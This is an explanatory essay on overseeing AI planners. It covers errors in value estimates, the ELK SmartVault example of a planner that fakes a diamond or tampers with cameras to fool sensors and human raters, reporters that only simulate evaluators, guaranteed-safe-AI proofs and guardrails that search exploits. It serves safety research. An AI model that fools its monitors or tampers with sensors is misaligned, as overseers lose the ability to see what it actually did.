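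Only the last check could have caught these mistakes. Someone who knows the clinic might notice that the objective gives no weight to spoiled medicine and ask whether the −1 for the bay accounts for ambulances. The objective is often a short formula that people can read and argue about, but the −1 comes from a trained network, so the overseer has much less information for judging it.

### Why the end of the plan is the weak point

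Suppose the penalty for blocking an ambulance should be 500 points, and an ambulance arrives during 1% of waits. The bay's value should then be five points lower, at −6, which makes the total −9. The robot should have waited in the yard, although every other number in the table was right.

We can work out how accurate the values have to be. A plan's total is $R+\gamma^H V$, where $R$ is the discounted sum of the predicted rewards and $V$ is the estimated value at the horizon $H$. Assume that the world model is perfect and that each $V$ is wrong by at most $e$. The plan with the highest total is certain to be the best only if it leads every other plan by at least

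$$2\gamma^{H}e$$

because the errors could raise one total and lower the other. The bay leads by two points without discounting, so each value would have to be accurate to within one point. A longer horizon reduces the effect of these errors. With a discount factor of 0.99, 90% of an error in $V$ reaches the total after 10 steps and 37% after 100. But a longer plan also gives errors in the world model more time to build up.

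An overseer can't tell from the search tree whether its estimates are right. These estimates determine the agent's choice because the search carries them back to the first move. A bigger tree doesn't solve this problem, since almost every new branch ends in another estimate.

An overseer has to look elsewhere for evidence, for example by continuing the search from the final state and checking whether the estimate still holds. This would show that a value of −1 was wrong if the model predicted a long, heavily penalized wait, but it would not reveal the missing ambulance if the longer search also left ambulances out.

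An overseer can also compare the planner's estimates for similar states. Lam and colleagues found two lines of play with nearly identical purchases and final states, but the planner predicted that it would destroy the enemy's top base in one and the bottom base in the other. A person can see that something is wrong without knowing which estimate is better.

The most direct evidence is a record of what happened after earlier visits to the same state, but rare harms take a long time to appear in it. If the robot blocks an ambulance 1% of the times it waits, it would have to wait about 300 times for a 95% chance that the record includes at least one such case.

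For safety, designers can sometimes avoid relying on the estimate of how well things will go after the horizon. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the black-box simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a simple, cautious backup. A program looks at least two steps ahead and checks that the backup could still bring the system to safety from there. If not, the backup takes over while it still can. The overseer then only needs to know whether the backup will still be able to bring the system to safety.

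At the clinic, the rule might be that the robot must always be able to clear the bay within 20 seconds. That would have let the ambulance in but would not have saved the medicine, because nothing in the system tracks the temperature.

### When the predicted picture looks fine

So far, the overseer has been able to tell a good predicted state from a bad one. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) argues that people may lose this ability with very capable planners, even if every prediction is correct. Its example is SmartVault, an AI system that guards a diamond. A learned model predicts what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People rate predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the planner carries out the sequence with the best predicted rating.

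The video shows a diamond on its pedestal if the planner keeps a thief out, but also if someone has replaced the diamond with a good fake or the planner has tampered with the camera. The ratings depend on the video, so all these plans can score equally well. A person who approves the predicted video can't tell from it whether the diamond is still there.

Real planners use scores with this gap. V-JEPA 2 scores plans by comparing its predictions with a goal photograph, so any two scenes get the same score if its encoder represents them identically.

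Christiano and colleagues think adding independent sensors, such as more cameras, is a good idea, but expect that a sufficiently sophisticated planner might find plans that fool all of them. They also consider it dangerous to depend on adding sensors faster than the planner can find ways to fool them. People could instead refuse to build planners whose actions nobody can follow, but if such planners work very well, somebody will have a strong incentive to build one.

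*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* argues that the world model must contain more information than the video shows. To predict that a fake diamond will appear on camera, the model has to represent the swap in some form. The paper therefore proposes adding a *reporter*, a network that reads the model's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer, and two different kinds of reporter would give the same answers on those cases. The *direct translator* puts what the world model represents into human terms, while the *human simulator* predicts what a person who saw the video and the actions would believe. Their answers differ when the tampering is too clever for people to notice, which is when the overseer most needs the truth.

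Christiano and colleagues look for training data that would separate the two. For instance, a person could operate the vault, try to fool other people and then record what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses, and the operator uses number 9 while the observers think only of numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates these observers gets the case wrong, so training would discourage it. Training on this case would not discourage a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100 weaknesses, even though that reporter would still miss an attack that depends on physics no human understands.

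AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training the world model may still find useful patterns faster than people and their assistants can learn to understand them. People might also try to adopt whichever model of the world predicts best, but that model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond". The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

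Christiano and colleagues apply a very demanding standard, rejecting a training method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. Their cases show that a reporter could be a human simulator, but not how often it would be. They call the vault a simplified caricature, and it is a prediction about future planners that isn't based on a real incident. Still, an overseer who wants to rely on a reporter needs some reason to think it is a translator, and correct answers to easy questions don't provide one.

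In 2021, they were optimistic about making significant progress within a year, but the problem is still open. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem applies to methods that do not favour one agent over another when both perform optimally under every change of conditions. An agent that simulates its evaluators can perform this well.

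Friedl and colleagues also describe a drone that sends its operator camera images and laser distance measurements. The operator receives all the data that the drone uses but can't interpret the laser readings, so the drone may estimate the distance to an obstacle much more accurately than the operator can. Full access to an agent's inputs therefore doesn't ensure that an overseer can use them as well as the agent does.

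The theorem rules out certainty, but not methods that usually work or methods that look inside the network. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes for truth in language models generalise reasonably well with limited supervision, and suggests they may help here. According to the paper, the main challenge is to find patterns that still hold for questions whose answers people can't verify.

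*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead trains a language model under evaluators of varying quality, in the hope that the model will later answer as an ideal evaluator would want. Both papers deal with language models, but the vault would require a probe for "the diamond is gone" in a model that predicts video. People could test that probe only on thefts they had staged or discovered.

### Proofs about a world model

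*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing the overseer's judgement of individual plans with proof. The proposal uses a world model and a *safety specification*, which defines acceptable effects on the world. A *verifier* then produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

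The agent doesn't have to plan with this world model, or plan at all. The guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret the agent, so a reactive policy could qualify too. Overseers can check the action by examining the model and the specification, which can both come from outside the agent. Chung and colleagues found something similar for prediction in Sokoban, where a separate world model made reactive agents at least as predictable as planners.

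The paper grades world models by how much safety they could provide. Most learned world models would be at Level 1, the level for trained black-box simulators. At Level 3, human experts have audited the whole model. At Level 4, someone has proved it is a sound simplification of physical laws.

A proof about a model is worth only as much as the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least

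$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

If each step has a 0.1% chance of error, the chance of no errors is 99% over ten steps and 37% over 1,000. The proof doesn't include the 0.1% figure, which someone has to establish by comparing the model with the world.

Critics focus on this point. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because people must now be convinced that the world model matches reality. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but the guarantee didn't cover the landing itself, or even a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

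*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be right without being exact. Suppose a nurse is crossing the clinic's yard. The robot can't predict where the nurse will go, but its model can allow for every path at up to two metres per second. After three seconds, the nurse could be anywhere within six metres of the starting point, so the robot has to stay out of that circle. A proof based on this model holds wherever the nurse goes, as long as the nurse stays under that speed. But it may also make the robot useless, because in a yard ten metres wide, the robot might have to stop every time somebody walked through.

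The two sides disagree about biology in much the same way. Dickson argues that nobody can predict precisely how a new virus will affect people without simulating an entire body for years. The other side replies that it would be enough to show that none of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell. That test would take far less work, but it would also rule out some helpful gene therapies.

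Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but a weaker reason to prefer proofs to tests. A proof covers only what is in the model. A month of trials at the clinic might reveal the ambulance problem even if nobody had thought of ambulances, though only if an ambulance happened to need the bay that month.

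The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on this idea through a £59 million programme, which Dalrymple led at first (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*). ARIA stopped a part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI systems, because general ones were improving so fast that it expected them to gain the needed abilities anyway (ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). It later cancelled a planned second phase of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects.

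Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in its May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that £18 million moved from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. The programme had originally also hoped for an international consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann thinks this consensus is now less likely to come in time.

ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence. The change also moves the programme into a field where the critics' objection is weaker, because a programming language can define exactly what a program does. Some earlier projects on physical systems continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains. But the cancelled phase was meant to show that quantitative safety guarantees can work in physical systems, which is the claim the critics doubt most.

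In a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple said that the work on world models was still mostly theory and that useful tools should arrive at the end of 2027. People would use these models to prove statements such as "the probability of three hurricanes at once is less than 1%". The models won't produce rollouts, so an overseer would have no predicted future to look at. Dalrymple expects many of the proofs to be too complex for anyone to understand, although they would rest on assumptions that scientists could just about audit.

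Ammann likewise expects that, as AI does more of the proving, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, and wants tools that help people examine them. Examining them is the last of the five checks. A machine can confirm that the robot obeys its rules, but someone still has to think of the cases those rules should cover, such as the ambulance.

Other researchers hope to make learned models easier to verify. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model alongside a symbolic summary that a program could analyse formally. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error of such a summary. Those measurements would help supply the missing $\epsilon$, at least for situations like the ones measured.

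### Guardrails on a latent state

LeCun's planner would apply "guardrail costs" to the predicted latent state at every step and a task cost to the final one. The slides don't explain how designers would connect these costs to real people and objects. Whether a rule such as "stay two metres away from people" protects anyone depends on what the latent state contains and what happens to that state during the search.

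The latent state has to distinguish dangerous situations from safe ones, which it can't do if the encoder has merged them, as with the pallet and the kneeling worker in aisle B. LeCun wants world models to ignore details that are irrelevant or unpredictable, but an unpredictable detail can be highly relevant to safety, such as a child beside the road. The model doesn't have to predict which way the child will run, but it has to represent that a child is there, and preferably the whole area the child could reach.

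The prediction must also preserve this information as far ahead as the rule applies. In the TD-MPC2 agent whose long-range predictions were nearly worthless, a guardrail on states predicted 30 steps ahead would have had almost no useful information.

Search makes these demands stricter, because a planner tends to find its model's mistakes. Suppose it considers 1,000 plans, and the 50 fastest are dangerous because they pass too close to people. The guardrail recognises each dangerous plan 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that it recognises all 50 is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. The other 92% of the time, at least one gets through, and the planner chooses a dangerous plan because all 50 are faster than any safe one. If the guardrail instead always recognises either all 50 or none, this happens only 5% of the time. The accuracy of a guardrail on a fixed set of test scenes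 is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work inside a planner.

The guardrail also has to learn what a person is. If designers train it on scenes that people have labelled safe or dangerous, it has the same problem as the reporter in the vault. It may learn to detect danger, or only what looks dangerous to someone watching the camera. Unlike a predicted video, a latent state may contain facts that the camera doesn't show. To use those facts, designers need labels from another source, such as a pressure mat in the warehouse aisle that could reveal a worker hidden behind a shelf.

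The rule also has to override the task when the two conflict. LeCun describes guardrails both as cost terms and as constraints. If contact with a person carries a 10-point penalty and the model predicts a 5% chance of contact, the expected penalty is half a point, so the planner would accept that risk for a shortcut that saves one point. A hard constraint would rule the shortcut out however much time it saved, but the designers would then have to decide what the robot should do when no plan satisfies every constraint.

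Developers could test much of this without asking an overseer to read a latent state. They could film pairs of scenes that differ only in the hazard, such as a pallet in one and a kneeling worker in the other, and compare the penalties the guardrail assigns. They should repeat the comparison on the predicted states at every step up to the horizon, and on plans the search has selected. If the guardrail assigns the same penalty to the worker and the pallet, raising that penalty won't help.
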